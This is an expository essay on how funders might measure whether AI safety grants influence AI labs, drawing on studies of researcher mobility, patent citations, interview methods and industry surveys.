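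An engineer might cite a former employer simply because it owns many patents in the field. To allow for this, the researchers paired each cited patent with a control, which was a patent of the same type and about the same date that the engineer had not cited. The former employer owned 8.39% of the cited patents and 3.49% of the controls, or about 48 patents against 20. They tested the difference with this formula, where n is the number of citations:

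t = (P_cited − P_control) ÷ √{[P_cited(1 − P_cited) + P_control(1 − P_control)] ÷ n}

Putting 0.0839, 0.0349 and 572 into the formula gives a t of about 3.5, so the difference is about three and a half times its standard error. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But the formula treats the 572 citations as independent, and they came from only 28 people, so the evidence is weaker than a t of 3.5 would normally indicate. The engineers also cited patents from their old region slightly more often than expected, but chance could explain that difference.

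The result shows that engineers kept using what they had learned at their old firms, but not that their new colleagues learned it. Song and colleagues' interviews and company records are more helpful here. In 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked overseas, and 12 of those had both earned graduate degrees in the United States and worked for companies there. As team leaders, they could act on what they knew. But hiring was one contribution among several, since Samsung was also licensing designs, getting help from equipment makers and spending heavily on its own research.

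In a companion study, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, examined when a new employer was more likely to use a hired engineer's earlier knowledge. They again used patents, this time for engineers who moved from firms in the United States to firms abroad. Transfer was more likely under three conditions:

- The new employer depended less on building on its own past work.
- The engineer's expertise was far from what the employer already knew.
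- The engineer worked outside the employer's core technologies.

If AI labs behave in the same way, the moves that most impress a funder may transfer the least knowledge. A well-known alignment researcher who joins a lab's large alignment team may mostly add to what the team already knows, while a specialist in an unfamiliar subject has more to teach a small new team. But patents record new inventions, so a study based on them would probably miss the help a safety researcher gives a lab by doing familiar work more carefully.

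### How much the new colleagues learned

The studies so far do not clearly separate the effect of a move from the reason for it. Firms try to hire people whose ideas they already like. If a firm uses someone's ideas after hiring them, it might have used those ideas without the hire.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, took patents that inventors had filed before changing firms and matched each with a similar patent whose inventor had not made that move. They then compared how often the hiring firm cited each group before and after the inventor arrived. Even before the move, the hiring firms cited the recruits' patents more than the matched ones, so comparing only later citations would have overstated the effect of hiring.

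Even after allowing for this, hiring raised the firm's use of the recruit's earlier inventions by about 202%, though citations of any particular patent remained rare. On average, a firm went from citing each of the recruit's earlier patents 0.0140 times a year to citing it 0.0396 times a year, or from about once in 71 years to about once in 25.

Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier work. Inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only about a third. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues learned from them, but it stayed steady. A funder should therefore be careful about saying that a lab learned something from a new hire. The hire may just be continuing the same work at the new lab, which could lose much of the benefit when that person leaves.

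Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that they did not fully establish cause and effect. A firm might hire someone because it has already decided to enter that person's field, in which case it would probably have started citing their work even without hiring them. Better matching can't rule this out; that would require something like randomly assigning inventors to firms.

Knowledge can also flow back to the organization that lost the employee. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their staff. Similarly, a researcher who leaves a safety nonprofit for a lab may be able to tell former colleagues which questions are worth studying, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement. This would improve the nonprofit's later advice, but a count of people joining labs would not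 measure that improvement.

### Who joins AI labs

Training programmes such as MATS publish the most about where AI safety researchers go. MATS said in an announcement for its summer 2026 programme that it had trained 446 fellows over four years. In another notice for that programme, it reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. Leaving out the latest graduates is reasonable, since they have had little time to find work, but the 80% figure therefore doesn't describe all the fellows.

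A funder also can't learn from it how many joined labs, because nonprofits, universities, startups and governments employ safety researchers too. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes MATS alumni as a "meaningful portion" of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes, without giving a number. Coefficient Giving has a stake in the programme looking successful because it has funded it since 2019, starting with a $250,000 grant when the programme was a side project run by students.

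One earlier group had much less success with labs. MATS followed up with scholars who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024 and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety by December 2024. Most of the scholars had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. Only a few months had passed, and some may have joined labs since. Still, a high share of alumni can work in safety while few or none work at labs.

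Labs' hiring practices help explain this. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate, or having a strong reference from a trusted colleague who had. It also found that labs separate safety research from building safety measures into products. They fill product safety jobs mainly with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. An outsider is therefore more likely to join as a researcher, and may still depend on someone else to put an idea into practice.

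Figures for other routes are scarcer. Nonprofits and universities rarely report how many safety researchers they lose to labs, and the MATS figures don't cover alumni's later moves between labs. Coefficient Giving says it competes directly with labs for grantmakers. Some of the people it tries to hire think they would do about as much good in a safety job at a big AI company, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. This suggests that labs have a strong pull, but it doesn't show how many people have joined them.

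Moves between labs deserve more attention from funders. A researcher trained by a grantee may join one lab and take the same habits to a second lab three years later. The funder would probably count the first move and miss the second, although the second lab might have more to learn. By then, it would also be hard to tell what the researcher learned from the grantee and what they learned at the first lab.

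### Joining a lab or advising it

Redwood Research's leaders seriously considered dissolving the organization after finishing their first paper on AI control, an approach they had developed to keep AI systems from causing serious harm even if the systems are trying to. Their plan was to publish the paper, draw attention to it, write some blog posts and then take jobs at AI companies to put control into practice there. When staff asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was that they weren't secure at all.

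For several reasons, Redwood's leaders decided against their original plan to join AI labs, though they still think it was reasonable. As employees, they could have worked on a lab's own models and argued for AI control in meetings that outsiders don't attend, but each of them would have been at only one company. By staying outside, Redwood can advise Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the same time and publish what it likes, but it has to persuade someone at each lab to do the work.

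The two choices would have looked very different to a funder who counts career moves. If Redwood had dissolved, the funder would have seen a group of researchers join labs and might have called the grant a great success. Because Redwood stayed together, the funder counts no moves. Yet Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has said that Redwood's first control paper influenced him quite a lot, and that influence didn't require anyone to change jobs. A low number of moves is therefore weak evidence against a grantee that has chosen to advise labs from outside.

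### What a move doesn't show

When a researcher joins a lab, the funder learns that a grantee's ideas could get there through that person. Several things can keep the ideas from reaching the lab, or make it look as if they did when they didn't.

Labs may hire people who already agree with them. If a lab has decided to monitor its models more closely, it will look for researchers who have worked on monitoring. The new monitoring will then appear around the time they arrive, even though the lab decided on it before hiring them. Labs' preference for people their staff have worked with makes this sequence more likely, since a lab can learn a candidate's ideas and start using them before it makes an offer.

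When a lab hires someone from a training programme, the ideas they worked on there may have come from that lab. MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Suppose a fellow spends three months on a project that an Anthropic mentor suggested, then joins Anthropic to continue it. The programme may have helped Anthropic find a good researcher, which is valuable, but it hasn't brought Anthropic an outside idea.

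Some people leave safety research when they join a lab, or combine it with other work. In a 2024 analysis, MATS listed three alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two were at Anthropic. One worked on its pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, and the other worked on both alignment and pretraining. Three people are a very small share of the alumni, but a funder who counts everyone at a lab as a success for safety would include the two at Anthropic.

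A hire may also change their mind. Colleagues, a large salary and private information can all contribute, and the private information may give them good reasons. A researcher who arrived thinking that a lab's tests were inadequate may learn that the lab has better ones it hasn't published, or may just get used to the ones they doubted, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

Finally, the hire may have no say in the lab's research. Samsung's returning engineers led development teams, whereas a junior researcher at a lab may run experiments that someone else chose. Job titles give a funder some evidence, since a person who leads a team has more chance to change its methods, but they don't show whether anyone took that person's advice. Asking movers what they brought with them would help, though their answers would also be imperfect evidence.

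### How many moves to credit

Even the number of moves that a grant caused is usually smaller than the number a funder can see. Suppose that a programme has 100 alumni and 20 of them join labs. If labs would have hired 12 of the 20 anyway, the programme caused at most 8 moves:

20 observed moves − 12 that would have happened anyway = 8

A funder that had spent $2 million on the programme might report a cost of $100,000 for each of the 20 researchers placed in a lab. If at most 8 of them joined a lab because of the programme, the cost for each additional researcher would be at least $250,000. Even among those 8, a move added little if the lab would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

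The 8 is a limit on extra hires, not on the programme's influence. The other 12 might have learned something at the programme that they wouldn't have learned elsewhere, and taken it to labs that would have hired them anyway. It's also possible that none of the 8 extra hires changed anything. A programme can affect who gets into a lab and what they know when they arrive, and a funder needs separate evidence for each.

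Alumni's own accounts suggest that the MATS programme both improves their skills and helps them get hired. In a MATS survey of 123 alumni from the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill. Another 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor, though people could appear in more than one group. A lab could benefit from better skills, while a résumé or a reference mostly affects who gets the job. Alumni chose whether to answer, and MATS warns that satisfied and successful people were more likely to do so.

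The 12 is the hardest number to find. Asking alumni whether a lab would have hired them anyway is unlikely to produce a reliable answer, because they don't know. It is better to compare them with people who almost got into the programme. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. Groups of mentors ranked the applicants they reviewed, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The people just below the cutoff probably resembled those just above it, so their careers give a rough idea of what the fellows would have done without the programme.

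In the example, a funder might find that 12 of 100 people on the waiting list joined labs, compared with 20 of 100 alumni. The difference is again 8, but with groups this small its standard error is about 5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 18 extra moves. Several years of data would narrow the range, but the comparison would still be imperfect. Mentors presumably had some reason for their rankings, and people on the waiting list may have attended a different programme that helped them just as much.

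### Testing whether knowledge passed

Someone with access to a lab's internal records could test for transfer more directly by comparing a team that a newcomer joined with a similar team that nobody joined, before and after the newcomer arrived. Singh and Agrawal applied this approach to patents.

Suppose a grantee trains researchers to repeat surprising experiments before reporting them, and one of them joins a lab. The invented figures below show the share of surprising results that each team repeats.

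| | Six months before arrival | Six months after arrival | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the newcomer | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Team without a newcomer | 10% | 25% | +15 points |

The newcomer's team already repeated 10 points more of its results than the other team before the newcomer arrived, perhaps because a careful team likes to hire careful people, so the newcomer can't be credited with all of its 25-point lead in the second period. The team's share rose by 30 points between the periods, but the other team's also rose by 15, perhaps because the whole lab had become more cautious. Subtracting the other team's rise allows for both the earlier lead and the lab-wide change, and gives an estimate of 30 − 15 = 15 points.

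The person running the test should then check who did the repeating. If the newcomer's own experiments account for 7 of the 15 points, only the 8 from colleagues suggest that the team has learned something. Checking again after the newcomer leaves would show whether the habit lasted.

The method assumes that the two teams would have changed by the same amount if nobody had joined. That assumption fails if the manager had already decided to repeat more experiments and hired the newcomer to help. The comparison can also understate the newcomer's effect if the second team copies the first. An evaluator could check whether the teams had been changing at the same rate over several earlier periods, and look at the manager's plans from before the hire. A single pair of teams would prove little, so the evaluator would want many.

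Outsiders rarely have any of this. They can usually learn which company a person joined and roughly when, but often not which team, and they can't see the team's experiments. Researchers who study other technology companies have similar trouble. According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Big Tech Inventor Mobility Leads to Higher Productivity*, a group without access to private employment data on inventors used public patent files instead and checked the moves against LinkedIn. That works for people who patent at both firms. Papers are the nearest equivalent for AI safety, but a researcher who stops publishing after joining a lab would drop out of the data just when a funder becomes interested.

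A funder can still try a cruder version with the papers that labs do publish. Suppose a lab began using a grantee's method only after hiring someone from the grantee, but before other labs did, and some of the lab's papers that use it don't list the newcomer as an author. That is reasonable evidence of transfer, though with a handful of labs and perhaps one or two relevant moves at each, it could also be a coincidence.

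## Interviews with lab staff

A funder who knows that a researcher joined a lab, or that a grantee advised one, can ask people there what happened next. An interviewer can also follow up on a vague answer, such as a simple yes to "Did this work influence you?"

To test a claim, the interviewer should first record the grantee's account of what it advised, who heard the advice, when, and what the lab did afterwards. The interviewer then asks people at the lab about the same decision without mentioning those details. Suppose the grantee says that it gave the advice in March, that the advice concerned one particular test, and that a manager resisted it at first. An employee who recalls the same details unprompted provides much better evidence than one who hears the grantee's story and agrees with it. If the claim were false, an employee would be unlikely to supply matching details unless the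 employee and the grantee had already discussed them.

### Keeping the grantee's name back

People who evaluate political campaigns have a similar problem. If an interviewer asks a legislator whether preschool is important, the legislator will probably say yes. The bellwether method avoids this by not telling interviewees beforehand which issue the interview is about. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* explains how the project developed the method to evaluate the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's grants to promote universal preschool in California.

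A bellwether is an influential person whose job involves following many policy issues, such as a legislator, a journalist or a business leader. The Californian bellwethers knew that the interview would cover education policy for children, but not that it was mainly about preschool. The interviewer first asked which three issues of any kind were at the top of the state's agenda. Anyone who named preschool then did so without prompting. Later questions asked about preschool directly, including who its main advocates were.

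Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* advises choosing at least half of the bellwethers from people with no special connection to the issue, because if they know about it, they are more likely to have learned of it from the campaign than from their own work. The evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, and the foundation funded none of them. Evaluators writing on AEA365, a blog for their profession, note that such interviews can also help people understand a campaign in retrospect.

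The method was designed to hide from interviewees which issue the interviewer is studying, but a funder of safety research could use it to hide which grantee is being studied. The interviewer might tell lab researchers that the conversation is about how their team chooses its safety tests, then ask what has changed their minds about testing over the past two years. Someone who then names the grantee isn't doing so to please the interviewer. To follow Coffman and Reed's advice, the funder should make sure that at least half of the interviewees have never worked with the grantee.

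An unprompted mention of a grantee may still reflect its fame. To check, the interviewer can ask the same questions at a lab the grantee has never dealt with. If five of 12 researchers name the grantee at the lab it advised and four of 12 name it at the other lab, most of the mentions probably reflect its reputation. If nobody at the other lab names it, the advice is a better explanation, although the first lab may have sought the advice because its staff already admired the grantee.

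Hiding which grantee an interview is about is probably harder in AI safety than in Californian politics, because the field is small and anyone who knows who is paying for the interviews can look up that funder's grants. An outside interviewer who asks about several funders' grantees in the same interview reveals less. Before the interview ends, the interviewer should say which grantee it was about and let the person withdraw any answer.

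### From open questions to the counterfactual

The order of the questions matters because an interviewer can't get an unprompted mention of the grantee once the interviewer has named the grantee. The sequence below is for interviewing a researcher who tests models.

| Question | What the answer can show |
|---|---|
| 1. What were the most important changes to how your team tests models in the past year? | If the change that the grantee claims comes up, the team probably thinks it mattered. If it doesn't, the change may be minor, secret or imaginary. |
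| 2. Where did the idea for that change come from? | Naming the grantee here is strong evidence that its work reached the team. Naming a colleague tells the interviewer whom to ask next. |
| 3. Did anyone outside the lab help? | Naming the grantee here is weaker evidence, because the question invites the researcher to think of outsiders. |
| 4. Have you used work by any of these groups? (The list includes the grantee.) | A yes shows that the researcher recognizes the name and may have used the work. It may also be politeness. |
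| 5. What did you learn from the grantee, when, and what did you do next? | Details help to show whether the team heard the idea, believed it or acted on it. |
| 6. What was your team planning before that, and who else was suggesting the same thing? | An existing plan or another adviser with the same idea makes it more likely that the lab would have made the change anyway. |

Suppose a researcher answers the first question by describing a new check for whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. She says a colleague proposed it and doesn't mention the grantee. When she sees the list, she remembers that the colleague had circulated a memo from the grantee. The team had planned to add the check the following year, she says, but it started in the spring because of the memo.

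If she is right, the grantee's work reached the team and led the lab to add the check several months earlier than it otherwise would have. A funder who had asked only the second question would have concluded that the idea came from inside the lab. The interviewer should now talk to the colleague, who may have had the idea before reading the memo.

The last question asks about plans because people can remember what they planned better than they can imagine a different past. "Would you have done this without the grantee?" invites a guess, while "What was on your list before the memo arrived?" has a factual answer that someone else on the team can confirm. Rohin Shah gave this kind of answer when he said that Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems.

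Lab staff may be unable to answer some of these questions without breaking a contract. The interviewer can ask for less detail, as in "Without telling me what the change was, did the idea start inside or outside the lab?" More people can answer that, but it gives the interviewer few details to compare with the grantee's account. The interviewer should also tell people to refuse any question they have doubts about answering.

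### Tracing weapons back to their ideas

In the 1960s the US Defense Department used interviews to trace how research had contributed to its weapons. It had spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know how useful the results had been. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope.

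Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor to find technology that the older one lacked. They asked the people who used each piece of new technology where it had come from. If they named someone, the team interviewed that person and asked the same question, continuing until it found whoever had the original idea. The teams called each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, an event. They had about three months for each system and documented 710 events. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

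The teams worked backwards because pilot studies had shown that researchers seldom know many of the eventual uses of their work. The same is probably true of safety researchers. An interviewer who starts with a change at a lab and asks where each idea came from may find influence that the grantee doesn't know about.

But working backwards from successful systems only finds research that someone used. The teams did not look for a comparison group of research that had no effect, partly because failure is hard to define. A funder could therefore learn from their method that a grant contributed to a lab's new test, but not what share of its grants had contributed to anything.

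The teams classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the science events, the scientist seemed to be thinking mainly about a practical problem rather than trying to extend knowledge for its own sake. Isenson concluded that research produced the most useful ideas for weapons when researchers knew in detail what problems engineers faced.

The teams also recorded how each idea reached the people who used it. In scientific research, personal contact accounted for 45% of the transfers and documents for 53%. In technology, personal contact accounted for 64% to 79%, depending on the kind of technology, and documents for at most 33%. These figures agree with Roach and Cohen's finding that citations miss much of what companies learn by talking to people. A funder of safety research would expect most transfers to happen through personal contact if its grantees mostly supply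 practical methods, though nobody has repeated the study in an AI lab.

### The short time window

Project Hindsight made basic research look almost useless for weapons, partly because its teams limited how far back they looked. They generally traced technology no further than 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. Some of the undirected basic research they found had taken 20 years or more to reach a weapon. Research that took longer would usually have fallen outside this period, as would older discoveries that engineers had learned as students and no longer thought of as research.

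Isenson acknowledged that the project supported no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected basic research, and he doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids. TRACES, a rival study for the National Science Foundation, looked back about 50 years and found a much larger role for basic research.

An interviewer at an AI lab can credit an idea's most recent source and miss the earlier ones. A researcher who is asked why the team adopted a test will probably mention a memo from last spring. The memo's writer may have got the idea from a theoretical paper published six years earlier, and an interviewer who stopped at the memo would give the paper's funder no credit. Asking each person where they got the idea would help, although the interviewer has to stop somewhere.

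### How far to trust the traces

Two teams separately studied the same torpedo to see whether the method gave consistent results. One documented almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events. This overlap is encouraging, but if the people they interviewed shared a mistaken memory, both teams would have recorded it.

The teams accepted people's claims to have invented something even without a patent or other supporting document, though they sometimes doubted those claims. Isenson did not consider this a weakness, since he mainly wanted to learn what working conditions produced useful research. If a group honestly but wrongly believed it had an idea first, its working conditions were still informative. A funder deciding which grantee to support, however, needs to know who actually had the idea.

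The Defense Department also had access that a funder of AI safety research lacks. Isenson used department staff because companies would respond more readily to the government than to another private organization, and because outside investigators might run into concerns about proprietary information. Even so, security restrictions prevented a full study of two nuclear warheads, so he left them out of some analyses. A foundation that interviews lab staff is in a similar position to the outside investigators he chose not to use.

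### When staff say "we thought of it ourselves"

A team at a lab may sincerely believe it had an idea first and still be wrong. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports interviews with 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States. Carol Weiss and two colleagues asked the officials whether and how they consciously used social science research to make decisions.

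| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 11% |
| Did not use it consciously | 22% |
| Used it, but described no use | 10% |
| Used it, and described general uses | 50% |
| Used it, and described specific uses | 7% |

Only about 11 of the 155 officials could describe a specific use of research, even though the interviewers pressed for examples to a point Weiss described as "verging on nagging". Many of the others said they read research to keep up with their field, or that it gave them general direction. One official who didn't consciously use research said that what they read "becomes a part of your experience". Weiss called it "knowledge creep" when research gradually changes how people think about a problem and they can't say which study was responsible.

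Some of the officials may just have been polite. Weiss became suspicious because the answers were so positive, but the detail in many of them persuaded her that they were honest. She did not report checking the answers against what the agencies had done, so a funder can't tell from the figures how much influence research had on those agencies.

The second half of Weiss's title refers to another difficulty, which is that large organizations often settle on a policy through many small steps by different people, without anyone making a clear decision. If ten researchers at a lab each adjust a test over a year, nobody may be able to say who decided to change it. The interviewer would learn more by asking what the test looked like at the start of the year and what prompted each adjustment.

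A lab employee who says "we thought of it ourselves" may be right, or may have absorbed an outside idea and forgotten its source. Weiss noted that even scientists, who are used to citing sources, find it difficult to trace where their ideas came from. The employee's answer should lower a funder's confidence in the grantee's claim of influence, but usually not by much.

The interviewer can look for evidence of influence that staff have forgotten. A team that uses an unusual term the grantee invented, or repeats an arbitrary choice from the grantee's published method, has probably come across the grantee's work. Coffman and Reed recommend a similar check for bellwether interviews, in which evaluators analyse whether the campaign's messages turn up in the way people talk about the issue. But if the team wrote the idea down before the grantee had told anyone about it, the grantee can't have been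 the source.

Without evidence of this kind, a funder shouldn't use knowledge creep to explain away a denial. Even a grantee whose work nobody at the lab had read could say that the lab had absorbed its ideas unconsciously.

The process can also take years. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, a set of notes from one of Weiss's lectures, describes her research on DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Many school districts kept the programme at first, but when Weiss's team interviewed them eight years after the first evidence appeared, many had cut it back or ended it. Teenage drug abuse had also stopped being a crisis by then, so the research was only one of several reasons. An interviewer who visited after two years could easily have concluded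 that the districts had ignored the research.

### Who agrees to talk

AI safety researchers are often willing to give interviews about their opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer wanted to collect views that existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations", including at labs. He or she asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause a catastrophe, what the safety community should do about it and what mistakes the community had made.

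Many participants, including Richard Ngo, allowed the interviewer to quote them by name. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time. But the interviewer asked for their personal views on the future of AI, so they could answer at length without revealing what their employers were doing.

People seem to be more cautious when asked about their employer. The inquiry into unpublished safety research, which covered labs' publication policies, relied on four unnamed people. Shah discussed Google DeepMind under his own name, but he mostly talked about published work. These few cases suggest that a funder can get people to say on the record which research they admire, but will usually have to offer anonymity to learn what a lab did with it.

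The interviewer and the employee should agree before the first question whether the report may quote the employee by name, quote them by role, or use their answers only as background. A role can still identify someone if only three people at the lab work on that kind of test. Combining answers from several labs protects people better, but a funder who receives only combined answers can't check a claim about one lab. The interviewer still knows who said what, which an anonymous questionnaire can avoid.

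The FAR.AI interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions, backgrounds and seniority, and partly because they were easy to find. No staff were available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential AI safety organization that the interviewer also approached, so MIRI had little chance to reply to the many participants who criticized it. A funder's study might similarly miss the lab team that rejected the grantee's advice.

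*Big Picture AI Safety* also warns that if four participants raised a point, the other 13 didn't necessarily disagree with it, because not every topic came up in every interview. Similarly, a lab researcher who doesn't mention a grantee hasn't denied its influence, so the interviewer has to ask about the grantee directly before counting that researcher as a no.

### Memory

Interviewers often arrive after people have forgotten the details. Project Hindsight's teams tried to find out how long researchers had waited for money before starting work. Very few mentioned a delay, and Isenson couldn't tell whether delays had been rare or people had forgotten them.

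It helps to interview people soon after the events they describe. Coffman and Reed describe the intense-period debrief, a method that the evaluation firm Innovation Network developed while studying a campaign for immigration reform in 2006. The campaigners were too busy to talk while Congress was considering a bill, so the evaluators waited until the rush ended to ask them what had happened, including in private. The weeks after a lab releases a model may be a similar opportunity, because staff have more time and still remember which arguments changed the plan.

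An interview soon after a lab's decision can miss influence that takes years to develop, so a funder who can afford it should interview staff then and again a year or two later. A dated copy of the grantee's memo can help staff remember the order of events, but the interviewer should show it only after asking the open questions, because it reveals which grantee the interviewer is interested in.

### Politeness and credit

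Lab staff may praise a grantee to be kind, or because they expect to meet its researchers again. To account for inflated ratings in a study of education campaigns, Brookings' *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016), researchers asked people to rate the influence of various groups, including one that didn't exist. Its score showed how much influence people would attribute to a group that had none, which gave the researchers a baseline for the real groups.

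Suppose lab staff rate a grantee 6 out of 10 for usefulness on average, and rate an invented group 4. The grantee then scores only 2 points higher than a group that doesn't exist. Asking about an invented group may not work well in a field as small as AI safety, where staff might notice that they had never heard of the group. A real organization that has never worked on the subject would be a reasonable substitute, though some staff may have found its work useful in ways the interviewer doesn't know about.

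The interviewer should also give little weight to praise without details. Coffman and Reed describe another method, in which campaigners rate how strongly each legislator supports their cause and how confident they are in that rating. Their confidence is lowest when, for example, a legislator says they "love the issue" in a small meeting where the legislator feels pressure to be positive. Much of a grantee's evidence that a lab liked its advice will come from meetings like that.

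People may also claim more credit than they deserve. The Project Hindsight team that studied the Minuteman II missile found that companies were much more willing than government laboratories or universities to report their contributions, because they hoped to profit. Government laboratories often had new staff, poor records and less reason to help. Isenson thought that the investigators' personal contacts in the department's own laboratories biased the results in the other direction, but he could not tell whether the two effects cancelled out.

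Grantees have mixed motives too. Innovation Network's *A Practical Guide to Advocacy Evaluation* warns that campaigns may overstate what they can achieve during a grant to satisfy a funder's reporting requirements, but may also avoid taking credit for successes to protect their alliances. A safety nonprofit that advises a lab might play down its role to stay on good terms with the lab's staff, who may want credit for their own work. The interviewer can ask each person to name other contributors, and look for someone with nothing to gain from the answer, such as an employee who has since moved to an unrelated team.

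### Loyalty and refusal

Current employees may want to show that their lab listens to good advice. Others may feel more loyal to the grantee, especially if they used to work there. The interviewer can ask everyone which outside advice the lab rejected, and why. People who can name rejected advice are more believable when they say the lab accepted other advice. Former employees may speak more freely, though some will hold grudges and others will have signed agreements not to criticize the lab. Interviewing people with different loyalties is most useful when they agree about something that one of them would rather deny.

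Refusals are harder to deal with because the funder doesn't know what the missing people would have said. Suppose an interviewer approaches 20 people at a lab, eight agree to talk, and six of those eight (75%) say that a grantee influenced their team. The share among all 20 could be anywhere from 30%, if all 12 who refused would have said no, to 90%, if they would all have said yes.

A funder should ask how many people refused to be interviewed, as well as what the others said. The people who refuse may know the most, since those closest to a sensitive decision have the most to keep secret. Offering a five-minute call with two questions may persuade some of them. Others will only talk to someone they have known for years, so a single round of interviews won't reach them, though continuing relationships with insiders sometimes can.

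## Anonymous surveys of research staff

An interviewer can talk to perhaps a few dozen people at a lab, while an anonymous questionnaire can reach hundreds. But nobody can follow up on a vague reply, so a survey is a poor way to check one grantee's story. It is better for estimating how common something is, for example what share of a lab's safety staff used outside research in the past year.

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking AI lab staff which outside safety research they use. The closest precedents are two surveys of American industry, where companies also kept much of their research secret.

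### How much later without the research?

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, estimated how much companies' new products depended on universities. He drew a random sample of 76 large firms in seven industries and asked their top research executives about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives estimated what share would have been impossible to develop, or substantially delayed (by a year or more), without academic research done in the previous 15 years. They also estimated what share the firm could have developed without that research, but with much more time and money. The table gives their answers for products.

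| Industry | Firms | Substantially delayed without academic research | Possible without it, but much slower and costlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6 | 27% | 17% |
| Instruments | 7 | 16% | 5% |
| Metals | 6 | 13% | 9% |
| Information processing | 25 | 11% | 17% |
| Electrical equipment | 14 | 6% | 3% |
| Chemicals | 15 | 4% | 4% |
| Oil | 3 | 1% | 1% |
| Average of the industries | | 11% | 8% |

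For processes, the averages were 9% and 6%. Mansfield (1998) updated the earlier study under the same main title, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, with similar data from 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the share that depended on academic research was still above 10%, and firms were putting the research to use sooner.

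Mansfield's question suits a funder because it includes the counterfactual. A colleague could dispute an executive's claim that a product would have arrived at least a year later without academic research, whereas merely calling the research useful commits the executive to nothing. The firms thought the delay would have averaged at least nine years, largely because their own researchers often had little incentive to do that kind of work. Mansfield thought such estimates could contain large errors and used eight years in his calculations.

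Mansfield's one-year threshold is probably too long for AI labs. It would exclude a safety check that a lab added four months earlier because of a grantee's memo, even though the lab might release several models in those months. A survey of lab staff could instead ask how many months later the lab would have made the change without the research.

The information processing firms, the closest in the table to AI labs, put more products in the second category than in the first. Likewise, a lab may be able to build its own version of a grantee's test but save a lot of work by using the grantee's. A funder who asked only what the lab couldn't have done alone would miss that help.

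Mansfield obtained data from every firm in his sample, though some needed considerable persuasion. Many executives used detailed figures from their staff, while others gave rough estimates. The question was also easy to answer honestly, because a firm reveals little by crediting academic research in general, whereas a lab reveals much more by crediting one small nonprofit with one change to its training.

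### Which routes managers rated important

The Carnegie Mellon Survey, which Roach and Cohen later compared with patent citations, also covered how research reached companies. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) describes the method. In 1994 the researchers chose 3,240 industrial research labs in the United States, telephoned each one to confirm whom to contact, and mailed that manager a questionnaire with a promise of confidentiality. After reminders, 1,478 replied, or 46%. The researchers then surveyed the labs that hadn't replied and found that 28% of them were ineligible because they did no manufacturing or no research. Excluding ineligible labs raised the response rate to 54%.

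Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002), in *Links and Impacts*, used the answers to study how public research influenced industry. The managers had rated the importance of each route on a four-point scale. Walsh (2001), in *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D*, gave the order in a talk:

1. Publications
2. Informal contact with academics
3. Conferences
4. Consulting
5. Contract research
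6. Hiring
7. Joint ventures
8. Patents
9. Licences

Two of the top four routes, informal contact and consulting, usually leave no public record. *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), a summary by INFORMS, the professional society that published the paper, describes consulting as about as important as publications, conferences and informal contact. The drug industry was unusual in relying heavily on patents and licences. Even there, managers rated publications and conferences higher, according to the National Academies' *U.S. Universities and Industrial Innovation*.

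The survey also covered labs with no patents in which to cite research. Roach and Cohen note that these made up about 24% of the labs that reported using public research. This coverage is the best reason for a funder to consider a survey. If managers at secretive companies will say in confidence that informal contact matters to them, staff at AI labs might too.

Walsh reported in his talk that 29% of American manufacturing used findings from university research and 22% used its instruments and techniques, but only 8% used its prototypes. A survey of AI labs could likewise ask separately about findings, methods and finished tests, because someone who has borrowed a way of measuring deception may not think of it as using a grantee's research.

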